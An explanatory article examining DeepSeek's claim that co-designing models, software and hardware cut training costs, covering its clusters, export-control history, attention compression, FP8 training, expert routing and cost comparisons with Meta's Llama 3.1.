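# DeepSeek's case for designing models and hardware together under limited compute

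## What does DeepSeek argue, and where did the argument begin?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes the models and much of the engineering behind them. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with machine learning. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a model called R1 and its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store. Much of the surprise was about cost, because DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, took less than $6 million of computing time.

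DeepSeek attributes its savings to co-design, which means choosing a model's architecture, software and hardware set-up together so that each suits the limits of the others. Its engineers make the case in two conference papers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 chips that dates from 2021. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained V3 on 2,048 newer chips.

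The argument is clearest in the later paper. Large models are limited by memory, by the speed of the links between chips, and by the computing power the arithmetic takes, which depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The biggest companies respond with clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. Zhao and colleagues argue that a team without that kind of money can still train a first-rate model by designing it around the hardware's weak points, "leveling the playing field for smaller teams".

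DeepSeek claims that fitting a model to its hardware saves money, which hardly anyone would dispute. It also claims that the saving is large enough to substitute for a much bigger cluster, and that claim needs numbers to support it. The description of DeepSeek's cluster as "smaller" also calls for some skepticism. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, and only four other companies in China had as many.

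### Why moving data can cost more than arithmetic

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. In a language model, nearly all of those calculations are part of matrix multiplications. The model's learned numbers, called weights, are stored in large tables, or matrices. To process a token, which is a word or part of one, the GPU turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another.

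A GPU has to fetch each of the model's weights from the memory next to the processor before using it. Suppose each weight takes two bytes. If the GPU is working on a single token, it uses each weight it fetches for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. But a modern GPU can do hundreds of trillions of operations a second, while its memory delivers only a few trillion bytes a second, so the arithmetic units would be idle about 99% of the time. If the GPU processes 200 tokens together, it uses each weight for 400 operations, and the time spent fetching roughly matches the time spent computing. Training uses large batches like this. Generating an answer one token at a time requires much more fetching per operation, and Zhao and colleagues identify memory access as the main bottleneck in that case.

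This is also why precision matters. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it uses and the time it takes to move, but makes rounding coarser.

A large model needs many GPUs, which constantly exchange results over two kinds of links. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, are the faster kind and connect GPUs that sit close together, usually the eight in one server, or node. Scale-out links are slower and connect nodes over InfiniBand or Ethernet, through network cards and switches. On the machines that trained V3, NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction and a network card carries 50.

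Zhao and colleagues show with an idealised sum how a link can set the pace for everything else. V3 is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model whose layers hold many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. If the experts lie on different GPUs, each token must travel to its experts and back at every layer. Say each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, each token goes to nine experts, and a token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a 50 GB/s link the round trip takes

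(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

V3 has 61 layers and alternates between two batches, so the chips can process one while data for the other moves between them. Each new token therefore takes at least 2 × 61 × 121 microseconds, or 14.8 milliseconds, which limits output to about 67 tokens a second however fast the chips calculate. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second at 900 GB/s, the speed of the links in an Nvidia system that joins 72 GPUs, though DeepSeek calls that figure purely theoretical.

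The imbalance is also getting worse. An and colleagues cite estimates that peak arithmetic speed triples every two years, while memory bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.6 and link bandwidth by 1.4. At those rates, the amount of arithmetic a chip can do for each byte it receives over a link roughly doubles every two years, so software that ignores the links wastes a larger share of each new generation's computing power.

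### The chip rules and the H800

The United States also chose to restrict link speed. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the arm of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued controls that required a licence to send advanced chips to China. The chip test took effect on 21 October. It covered only chips with both a total transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 GB/s and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.

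The rule covered Nvidia's A100, then its leading chip, and its successor, the H100, but it did not cover a chip with slower links. By March 2023 Nvidia had a version of the H100 for China, the H800, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia had cut the chip's NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions, but left its speed at the arithmetic that matters for AI far above the rule's threshold. The utilisation figures that Zhao and colleagues give for V3 imply a peak of about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a score of about 15,800.

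Nvidia made the A800, a version of the A100 for China, by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. CSIS reports that officials had expected a new chip for China to take Nvidia years. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022.

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that data-centre chips scoring as low as 1,600 also needed a licence if their performance per square millimetre was high enough, which stopped buyers from making up the difference with more of the weaker chips. Nvidia (2023) listed the H800 among the affected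 products in a filing the same day. Fortune (2023) reported that the rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but a week after the announcement the government told Nvidia it applied at once. Nvidia could therefore legally ship the H800 to China for well under a year.

### Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster built for price

These rules can explain only some of DeepSeek's engineering. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concludes that outside constraints, some of them American, pushed the company to innovate where richer competitors had not bothered. V3 partly supports this, since Zhao and colleagues describe design choices that respond directly to the H800's slow NVLink. But Fire-Flyer 2's designers chose its hardware in 2021, a year before the rules, to reduce costs.

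They also had small models in mind. Most of the networks that researchers trained at that time, for recognising images or classifying text, had fewer than a billion weights. Such a model fits on one GPU, and the GPUs need to exchange little data. An and colleagues compare their design with the DGX-A100, Nvidia's own server, which holds eight A100s in a form called SXM. NVLink joins all eight at 600 GB/s, and nine network cards connect them to the outside. Fire-Flyer 2 used A100s built as expansion cards for standard PCIe slots. Each node had eight of them, at first without NVLink, and a single network card of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. The processors had half as many cores as the DGX's, and the node had a quarter of its main memory.

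The PCIe cards reached about 83% of the DGX's speed on 16-bit matrix multiplication, performing 220 trillion operations a second per GPU compared with the DGX's 263 trillion. The PCIe node cost 60% as much as the DGX and drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200.

The designers also saved on the network. A cluster like this connects its nodes through a fat tree, in which "leaf" switches attach to the servers and "spine" switches join the leaves. With 40-port switches, two layers can serve 800 connections. Fire-Flyer 2 had about 1,250 GPU nodes and nearly 200 storage servers, too many for one such tree. Instead of adding a third layer, the usual solution, the designers built two trees and ran a few cables between them. Their scheduling software allows at most one job at a time to span both trees, and arranges it so that only one pair of nodes communicates between them. The whole cluster needed 122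 switches, while a DGX cluster with 10,000 network connections would need 1,320.

| Relative cost | Fire-Flyer 2 | Same nodes, three-layer network | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 122 | 200 | 1,320 |
| Network | 350 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Servers | 11,250 | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 11,850 | 23,000 |

The total comes to half the price, and cheaper servers account for about two-thirds of the saving. Nearly all the rest comes from using one network card per node, which allows a smaller network to connect the nodes. The two-tree layout, the cleverest part of the hardware design, saves 250 units out of 11,400, or about 2%. So Fire-Flyer 2 was cheap mostly because High-Flyer bought less. Co-design made the lesser hardware usable through work on the software.

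### HFReduce

The main piece of that software is a library called HFReduce. When many GPUs train one model, each usually holds a full copy and works on different examples, so each computes its own gradients, the numbers that show how every weight should change. Before the next step, all the GPUs must add their gradients together and receive the total, an operation called allreduce. Nvidia's standard library for allreduce, NCCL, passes data from GPU to GPU around a ring. That works well over NVLink. On Fire-Flyer 2, the same traffic had to go through the slower PCIe slots, and the AMD processors in the nodes lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network card.

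HFReduce takes another route:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients, in chunks, into the main memory of its node. A separate copying unit on the GPU does this, so the GPU can go on calculating.
2. Once a chunk has arrived from all eight GPUs, the node's central processor (CPU) adds the eight versions together.
3. The nodes exchange these sums over the network along two overlapping trees, adding as they go, until every node has the grand total.
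4. The CPU sends the total back to the eight GPUs. It can write to four of them after reading main memory once.

In a ring of *n* GPUs, each unit of data makes 2*n* − 1 hops, which uses (2*n* − 1)/*n* units of PCIe capacity per GPU, or nearly two. HFReduce uses only one, for a trip out and a trip back. In tests with 186 mebibytes of data on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, An and colleagues measured 6.3–8.1 GB/s between nodes for HFReduce and 1.6–4.8 GB/s for NCCL. Training VGG16, an image-recognition network, took about half as long with HFReduce as with the standard software.

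Memory bandwidth limits HFReduce to about 13 GB/s, because each unit of gradient data requires 24 reads and writes in main memory, which delivers 320 GB/s in practice. HFReduce reached only 8 GB/s because two of the eight GPUs share one connection to the CPU.

To save money, the designers did not build a separate storage network, so the single network card also had to carry training data from the storage servers. They put each kind of traffic in its own lane and switched off the network's standard congestion control, because they found no settings that suited both gradients and files. All this took several dozen in-house developers. The price comparison leaves out their pay, which An and colleagues describe as a fraction of the cost of thousands of GPU servers.

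HFReduce's lead over NCCL is specific to this machine. NCCL performed badly there because the cheap nodes lacked the links that Nvidia built it to use. DGX machines have those links, so their owners don't have the problem that HFReduce solves.

### How the design held up once language models arrived

The claim of 80% of the performance at half the cost therefore holds only for work that doesn't need more network capacity than Fire-Flyer 2 has. The 83% figure measures how fast a GPU multiplies matrices, not how fast GPUs exchange results. Fire-Flyer 2 has one network connection for every eight GPUs, while the DGX cluster in the comparison has one for each GPU, so Fire-Flyer 2 has about an eighth of the network capacity.

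Language models need more bandwidth between GPUs. They are often too large for one GPU, so engineers split single layers across several, which must then constantly exchange partial results. When High-Flyer's researchers turned to such models, they retrofitted the A100s with NVLink bridges. The bridges run at 600 GB/s but connect the GPUs only in pairs, while a DGX server connects all eight. The bridges also caused problems, with NVLink faults making up 43% of the 12,970 GPU errors that the operators logged in a year.

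With the bridges in place, An and colleagues measured how much training sped up as they added GPUs. DeepSeekMoE-16B, an early mixture-of-experts model, took 79.6 seconds per training step on 40 GPUs and 10.7 seconds on 320, which is 93% of a perfect eightfold speed-up. On 640 GPUs, a step took 6.5 seconds and efficiency fell to 76%. For LLaMA-13B, a conventional language model from Meta, they report 91% efficiency going from 64 GPUs to 512, but the step times they give (64.1 and 9.7 seconds) work out to about 82%.

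These are respectable results for such a low-bandwidth network. Some loss of efficiency is normal in this kind of test because the total work per step is fixed, so each GPU has less to calculate as more are added. It is hard to say how much of the drop at 640 GPUs, about a sixteenth of the machine, is due to the network, because the paper has no matching run on a DGX cluster.

The builders' plans for the successor are the best evidence of where the design reached its limit. The successor was to train mixtures of experts, whose tokens travel between GPUs at every layer, so An and colleagues went back to one network card per GPU, the same ratio as in Nvidia's own servers. To save money, they turned instead to cheaper Ethernet switches and a network made of several parallel two-layer trees. In the cluster that trained V3, each node has eight network cards for its eight H800 GPUs, which come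 in the SXM form that Fire-Flyer 2 did not use.

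## How does DeepSeek-V3 work around limits on memory, interconnect and precision?

The cluster that trained V3 had one network card per GPU, which removed Fire-Flyer 2's main weakness. But V3 has 671 billion weights, far more than Fire-Flyer 2's designers had planned for, and the cluster's H800 GPUs have NVLink connections less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek adapted both the model and the software to these limits.

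### Storing less for each token

Attention lets each token in a language model draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares a new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to the result. Each of V3's 61 layers has 128 attention heads, which do this in parallel with their own queries, keys and values.

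The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a KV cache and rereads the whole cache for every new token. Conversations processed together can share each fetch of the weights, but not the cache reads, because each conversation has its own cache, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out. Standard attention performs about one operation per byte it reads, but Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, calculate that an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

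DeepSeek's answer is multi-head latent attention (MLA). In each layer, V3 compresses a token into one "latent" vector *c* of 512 numbers and caches only that. A learned matrix *U* could expand *c* into a key for each head, but while generating text the model never needs to do this. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying its query *q* with the key *Uc*, and

*q* · (*Uc*) = (*U*ᵀ*q*) · *c*.

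The model can therefore apply *U* once to the new query instead of to thousands of cached vectors. A similar rearrangement works for the values.

Word order complicates this. Models like V3 record a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position. That rotation would come between *q* and *U* and differ for every cached token, which would rule out the shortcut. So V3 puts the positional information in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. With two bytes per number, the cache takes

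61 layers × (512 + 64) numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token.

Full keys and values for 128 heads, at 128 numbers each, would take about 4 million bytes, or 57 times as much.

Other companies also avoid storing full keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key and a value. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 126 layers with eight key-value pairs each, and every key or value has 128 numbers.

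| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 126 |
| Numbers cached per token and layer | 576 | 2,048 |
| Cache per token | 70,272 bytes | 516,096 bytes |
| Cache for a 128K-token context | 9.2 GB | 67.6 GB |

The cache for a single long conversation with Llama would nearly fill an H100's 80 GB of memory. The model must read the cache once for each new token, which would take about 20 milliseconds at the H100's memory speed, compared with 3 for V3. MLA accounts for only part of this sevenfold gap, because Llama also has twice as many layers. Per layer, Llama's cache is 3.6 times as large.

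MLA saves memory but needs more arithmetic, because each head now works with vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) also describes this tradeoff. In *NVFP4-MLA*, a paper from Nvidia, Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that MLA needs 4.25 times the attention arithmetic of a grouped-query design with eight key-value pairs. By their formulas, MLA performs about 240 operations for each byte of 16-bit cache, close to the 295 that an H100 can sustain, so most of the extra work uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Zadouri and colleagues measured MLA running at 610 trillion operations a second on an H100 with a peak of 989 trillion.

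MLA also works less well when several GPUs split a model's attention heads. Every head needs the whole latent vector, so every GPU must store and read all of it. In a test model with 1.47 billion weights, Zadouri and colleagues found that MLA needed 1,152 bytes per token and layer on each GPU, whether they used one GPU or two. A grouped-query version needed 2,048 bytes on one GPU but 1,024 on each of two, which is less than MLA needed. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) likewise finds that MLA's load per GPU stays constant however many GPUs share the work. Operators can avoid the duplication by giving each GPU its own conversations, but then GPUs with short conversations must wait for those with long ones.

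Compression could also make a model worse. To test this, Zadouri and colleagues trained models on the same text with different kinds of attention. At 876 million weights, MLA predicted text slightly better than standard attention and averaged 56.7% across seven benchmarks, against 56.0%. At 1.47 billion weights, it again predicted text slightly better but averaged 59.1%, against 60.1%. Compression seems to do little harm at this scale, but V3 is more than 400 times larger.

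### Using a fraction of the weights

V3's mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic. In most layers, a small part of the model called a router scores 256 experts for each token. The eight with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their outputs. Another expert, called the shared expert, processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any one token.

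Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, plus those for attention. Zhao and colleagues put the total at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Even Alibaba's Qwen-72B, a dense model with 72 billion weights, needs 394 billion. The tenfold saving over Llama is the largest number in DeepSeek's case, but it compares only the amount of arithmetic. It doesn't show how large a dense model would have to be to match V3.

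The inactive weights still take up memory. At one byte each, V3's weights come to 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a node of eight 80 GB GPUs. The experts also need large batches to run efficiently. An H100 must use each 16-bit weight it fetches on about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, and each expert receives on average one token in 32, so the batch has to contain about 9,600 tokens. DeepSeek gets batches this large by spreading the experts over many GPUs and pooling the tokens. This arrangement, called expert parallelism, shifts much of the load from arithmetic to the links between GPUs.

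### Training in 8 bits

Most developers at the time trained in BF16, a 16-bit number format. V3 does most of its large matrix multiplications in FP8, which has 8 bits. This halves the data the chip has to move for these multiplications, and Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, multiply FP8 numbers twice as fast as BF16 numbers. Zhao and colleagues say that no open model of this size had used FP8 for training before, although Nvidia's software already supported it.

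Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so software must scale numbers to fit the range. When a whole matrix is scaled together, a single outlier can cause small numbers throughout it to round to zero. Suppose the largest number in a matrix is 1,000. Scaling the matrix so that this number becomes 448, the highest value in the common FP8 format, shrinks an entry of 0.001 to about 0.00045, which rounds to zero.

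V3 limits the damage from outliers by using many scaling factors. Each group of 128 numbers in a token's data has its own factor, and so does each block of 128 × 128 weights. An outlier then affects only its own group or block.

Another weakness of Hopper chips is that they lose precision when adding up the products in a matrix multiplication. Their tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, align 32 products at a time to the largest and keep only 13 bits after the binary point, so any product less than about one eight-thousandth the size of the largest is lost. DeepSeek's software works around this by moving partial sums to the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, which apply the scaling factors and add the sums at higher precision. Moving the sums takes time, so V3 loses some of the speed it gains from FP8. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, applies scaling factors inside the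 tensor cores.

To check whether FP8 reduced accuracy, DeepSeek trained versions of its previous model, V2, with 16 billion and 230 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy was less than 0.25% lower with FP8 than with BF16 in both cases. The larger model is about a third of V3's size, so this is much stronger evidence than the small-scale tests of MLA. DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison at full size because of the cost.

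### Sending tokens to fewer nodes

Expert parallelism works poorly on the H800 if tokens can be sent to experts on any node, because in practice NVLink carries about 160 GB/s between GPUs in the same node, while a network card carries about 40 GB/s between nodes. Zhao and colleagues consider 64 GPUs spread across eight nodes, with each GPU holding four of a layer's 256 experts. If sending a token over the network once takes time *t*, sending it separately to eight experts on eight nodes takes 8*t*.

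V3 sends only one copy of a token to each node, and the GPU that receives it forwards it over NVLink to any others that need it. A token with experts on *M* nodes then takes *Mt* of network time instead of 8*t*. DeepSeek also built a limit into the model, which it calls node-limited routing. It divides the experts into eight groups of 32, puts each group on one node, and lets the router choose experts from at most four nodes for each token. Network time therefore never exceeds 4*t*.

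The four-node limit probably contributes less than half of that saving. If the router chose eight experts at random, they would lie on 5.3 nodes on average, so sending one copy per node would by itself reduce the time from 8*t* to about 5.3*t*. The limit cuts the remaining time by about a quarter. It also removes the worst cases, which matters because GPUs often have to wait for the slowest transfer. Forwarding adds little time because, with two chosen experts per node, NVLink can deliver both copies in half the time the network needs to bring the next token.

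In exchange, the router sometimes has to skip a high-scoring expert because it is on a fifth node. Zhao and colleagues say they tested the effect on accuracy, as they did for MLA and FP8, but they give no figure for this rule. The rule is the clearest example of designing a model to fit its network, but it has the least published evidence about what the model loses.

### Hiding the remaining traffic

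Even with this limit, tokens spend a long time in transit. To keep the GPUs busy during that time, V3's training software, DualPipe, splits the work into small batches and schedules them so that while one batch's tokens travel to their experts, the GPU computes attention or runs experts for another.

DualPipe also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the idle time caused by pipeline parallelism, in which different GPUs hold different layers and pass batches from one to the next. The later GPUs have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them, and the early ones run out of work before the last batch is finished. Zhao and colleagues report that GPUs spent about 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second training step waiting.

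DeepSeek also trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across GPUs, because it would have needed more NVLink bandwidth than the H800 has.

Overlapping computation with communication takes up some of the GPU's processor cores, because the GPU has to manage the traffic itself. These cores prepare network messages, forward tokens over NVLink, add up the experts' results and convert number formats. During training, up to 20 of them do this instead of running the model. That is up to 15% of the cores if the H800 has 132, as the H100 does. On Fire-Flyer 2, HFReduce instead used the GPU's separate copying unit and left the addition to the CPU. When V3 generates text for users, DeepSeek leaves the transfers to the network cards and keeps all the cores for computation.

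DeepSeek also looked for ways to send fewer bytes. V3 sends tokens to the experts in FP8, which halves that traffic, but the results come back in BF16 because they need more precision. For these results, DeepSeek tried its own format, LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of numbers. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, the 8-bit version was more accurate than FP8, and a 10-bit version did about as well as BF16. But DeepSeek didn't use the format, because Hopper GPUs calculate logarithms too slowly and converting the numbers during a transfer could add 50–100% to the overhead.

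The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per second on each GPU. At 250 billion operations per token, each GPU did 385 trillion useful operations a second, or 39% of its 16-bit peak. Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Because V3 does much of its arithmetic in FP8, where the chip's peak is twice as high, the share of available capacity it used was lower than 39%.

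### Eight small networks instead of one large one

The network in V3's cluster builds on an idea from Fire-Flyer 2, which used two separate trees of switches to avoid a third layer. V3's cluster has eight two-layer trees, called planes, and each of a node's eight network cards connects to a different one. With 64-port switches, each plane can serve 2,048 cards, so eight planes can connect 16,384 GPUs. Congestion in one plane doesn't spread to the others, but a message that has to change planes must first pass through another GPU's card in the same node, which adds a delay.

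Zhao and colleagues compared the multi-plane network with a conventional single network by rewiring the cluster and training V3 on all 2,048 GPUs. Training processed 272.80 billion tokens a day on the multi-plane network and 272.52 billion on the conventional one, a difference within measurement error.

Any gain from the multi-plane network therefore has to come from cost. By the paper's estimates, it costs $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer tree. For 16,384 GPUs, the saving would be about $51 million. But DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 GPUs, which an ordinary two-layer tree can also serve for $4,390 each, so by this estimate the design saved nothing. Zhao and colleagues say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster from growing to the size where it would have saved money.

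### The limit on output speed

Even with these techniques, link speed still limits how fast the model can generate text. The theoretical maximum is 67 tokens a second over 50 GB/s links and about 1,200 over 900 GB/s links. Both figures already assume that data is sent to the experts as 8-bit numbers and that two batches overlap. They also assume that computing never takes longer than communicating, but in long conversations attention usually takes up most of the time.

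V3 can generate more than one token per pass through the model. An extra layer predicts one token further ahead, and the model checks that prediction during its next pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of these predictions are right and that this technique, called multi-token prediction, makes generation 1.8 times as fast. In the idealised calculation, that would raise the limit to about 120 tokens a second for each user. But half of the 32 tokens that each GPU processes at a time would then be unchecked predictions, so the GPU could serve only half as many users at once.

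Returning the experts' results in 8 bits as well, which DeepSeek was still testing, would cut the traffic by a third. Together the two changes would raise the limit by a factor of 2.7 at most, while the faster links raise it by a factor of 18.

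## Does the evidence show that co-design made training cheap?

The widely cited figure for V3's training cost comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the GPU hours its H800s spent on each stage of training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
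| Extending the context to 128K tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported GPU-hours are credible. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 GPUs process 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the figure in the table. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement only shows that the company is consistent. Stronger evidence is that the hours imply an ordinary MFU of 39%. If DeepSeek had used three times as many hours on the same text, its engineers would have been running the chips at 13% of peak, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their work.

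The reported cost covers much less than the headlines suggested. According to the technical report, it includes only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It therefore also excludes salaries and any failed attempts, and it counts rent for the cluster instead of the purchase price. The $10,000 for post-training is especially incomplete because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distilling from one of its R1 models, and the table omits the cost of training that model.

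One outside estimate of DeepSeek's total spending is hundreds of times larger than its reported training cost. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company spent about $1.6 billion on servers and $944 million on operating them. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They expressed most confidence in a lower figure of more than $500 million for hardware over the company's history.

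None of this contradicts the $5.6 million figure. A fleet of 50,000 GPUs is used over several years for serving users, running experiments and trading for a hedge fund, while V3's run used about 4% as many GPUs for under two months. But the larger figures show what a company needs before it can do a run like V3's. According to Patel and colleagues, MLA alone took a team several months to develop. Testing whether co-design made training itself cheap requires comparing V3's final run with another developer's.

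### Where the saving over Llama comes from

Meta is one of the few large developers to have published the numbers needed for a comparison. Its model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* covers the whole family and lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. At $2 an hour, that would cost $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3. The hours are comparable because the H100 and H800 are equally fast at the relevant arithmetic.

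Neither company has published a breakdown of the gap, so the one below is a rough calculation from their figures. Speed here means total operations divided by total GPU time.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
| Training tokens | about 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.0 |
| Operations per second per GPU | 331 trillion | 369 trillion | 1.1 |
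| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.79 million | 11.1 |

Nearly the whole gap comes from the first row, the arithmetic that V3 avoids by using a mixture of experts. Both models trained on almost the same amount of text, and V3's GPUs worked only about a tenth faster. Even that difference is doubtful, because Meta's total may include time lost to interruptions.

V3 seems to be at least as good a model as Llama; the comparison would be unfair if it were worse. DeepSeek reports that V3 scores 88.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Meta reports 87.3% and 50.7% for Llama. The two companies ran their own tests, so small differences mean little.

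A larger problem with the comparison is that Llama 3.1 405B may have used far more computation than its capability required. Zhao and colleagues describe dense models with about 70 billion weights as similar in capability to DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor. V2 needs 155 billion operations per token and Qwen-72B needs 394 billion, so by DeepSeek's own figures, V2's experts cut computation per token by a factor of about 2.5 at equal quality. If V3's saving was similar, most of the tenfold gap reflects Meta's choice of a very large dense model. General progress also accounts for some of the gap. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, the five months between the two releases would account for a factor of 1.8, though sparse models are themselves part of that progress.

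It is also debatable how much of the saving from a mixture of experts comes from co-design. Using fewer weights per token cuts the arithmetic on any hardware, and DeepSeek's technical report traces the idea to earlier designs such as Google's GShard. DeepSeek's contribution was to use more and smaller experts, and to keep them equally busy with little loss of model quality. When choosing experts, the router adds a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Without some correction of this kind, a few GPUs would receive most of the tokens and the others would wait for them.

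### What the systems work added

The remaining techniques had to ensure that reducing arithmetic also reduced training time. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the natural measure of their success. V3's MFU is 39%, or 43.7% if one also counts the half of the attention calculation that a language model doesn't need because tokens don't attend to later ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 38–43%. The two models also have almost identical throughput per GPU, at 385 or 432 trillion operations per second for V3 and 380–430 trillion for Llama 3.

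This result is surprising because Meta trained in BF16, so FP8 should have put V3 well ahead. The most likely explanation is that other overheads offset the gain. Idle time and the cores reserved for communication together took up to roughly a quarter of the machine's capacity, and moving partial sums out of the tensor cores took additional capacity.

So DeepSeek's systems work mainly made up for heavy traffic between GPUs and slowed links, letting V3 train at the speed Meta reached with a simpler model and full-speed links. That could still have saved a lot of money. If the traffic had halved V3's speed, the run would have cost $11 million instead of $5.6 million. But DeepSeek hasn't published a full-size run with one technique removed, so outsiders can't tell how slow V3 would have been without DualPipe or node-limited routing. The only full-size comparison, between two network layouts,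 showed no difference in speed.

FP8 can at most double the speed of the arithmetic and halve the data traffic, so the same run in BF16 would have cost no more than about $11 million, still less than a fifth of Llama's training cost. FP8 also didn't give DeepSeek an edge over everyone, since Patel and colleagues report that the leading American labs had already used it for some time.

Large companies also routinely fit their software to their networks. Meta's 24,000-GPU cluster has only a seventh of full bandwidth at the top layer of its network, and Meta arranged training to keep the heaviest traffic inside a server and send the traffic that best tolerates delay across the network. DeepSeek differs in that it also changed the model.

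The evidence for co-design is stronger for serving users than for training. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' estimates, measured R1 on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Without special software, each GPU produced about 1,000 tokens a second. Spreading the experts over many GPUs, and using separate GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers, raised this to about 8,000. Multi-token prediction raised it to about 14,000, a gain of 1.75 times, close to the 1.8 that DeepSeek reports. DeepSeek uses all three methods, and two of them depend on how it designed the model.

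Better hardware mattered just as much in the same tests. The best set-up on the GB300 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs by NVLink, had about 17 times the throughput of the best H100 set-up when both used FP8, and 32 times when the newer machine used FP4. The H100 set-up was already highly optimised, so software optimisation had not made up for the older chip.

### What DeepSeek kept and dropped in V4

DeepSeek's next major design is another test of V3's design choices, because DeepSeek would presumably keep those that were good on any hardware and, once it could, drop those that were workarounds for the H800. In April 2026 it released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights with 49 billion active per token, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion with 13 billion active. Both keep the mixture of experts and multi-token prediction but drop node-limited routing and MLA.

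*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes a rule for when communication stops being a bottleneck. Let *h* be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and *d* the width of an expert's inner layer. An expert consists of three matrices of *h* × *d* weights, and each weight takes two operations per token, which makes 6*hd* operations. Sending the token takes *h* bytes in FP8, and returning the result takes 2*h* bytes in BF16. If a chip can perform *C* operations per second and its link carries *B* bytes per second, the transfers can hide entirely behind the arithmetic when

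*C* ÷ *B* ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d*.

For V4-Pro, *d* is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. The limit rises with the width of the experts, so choosing wider experts makes a slow link less of a problem. V4-Flash's experts are two-thirds as wide, so its limit is 4,096.

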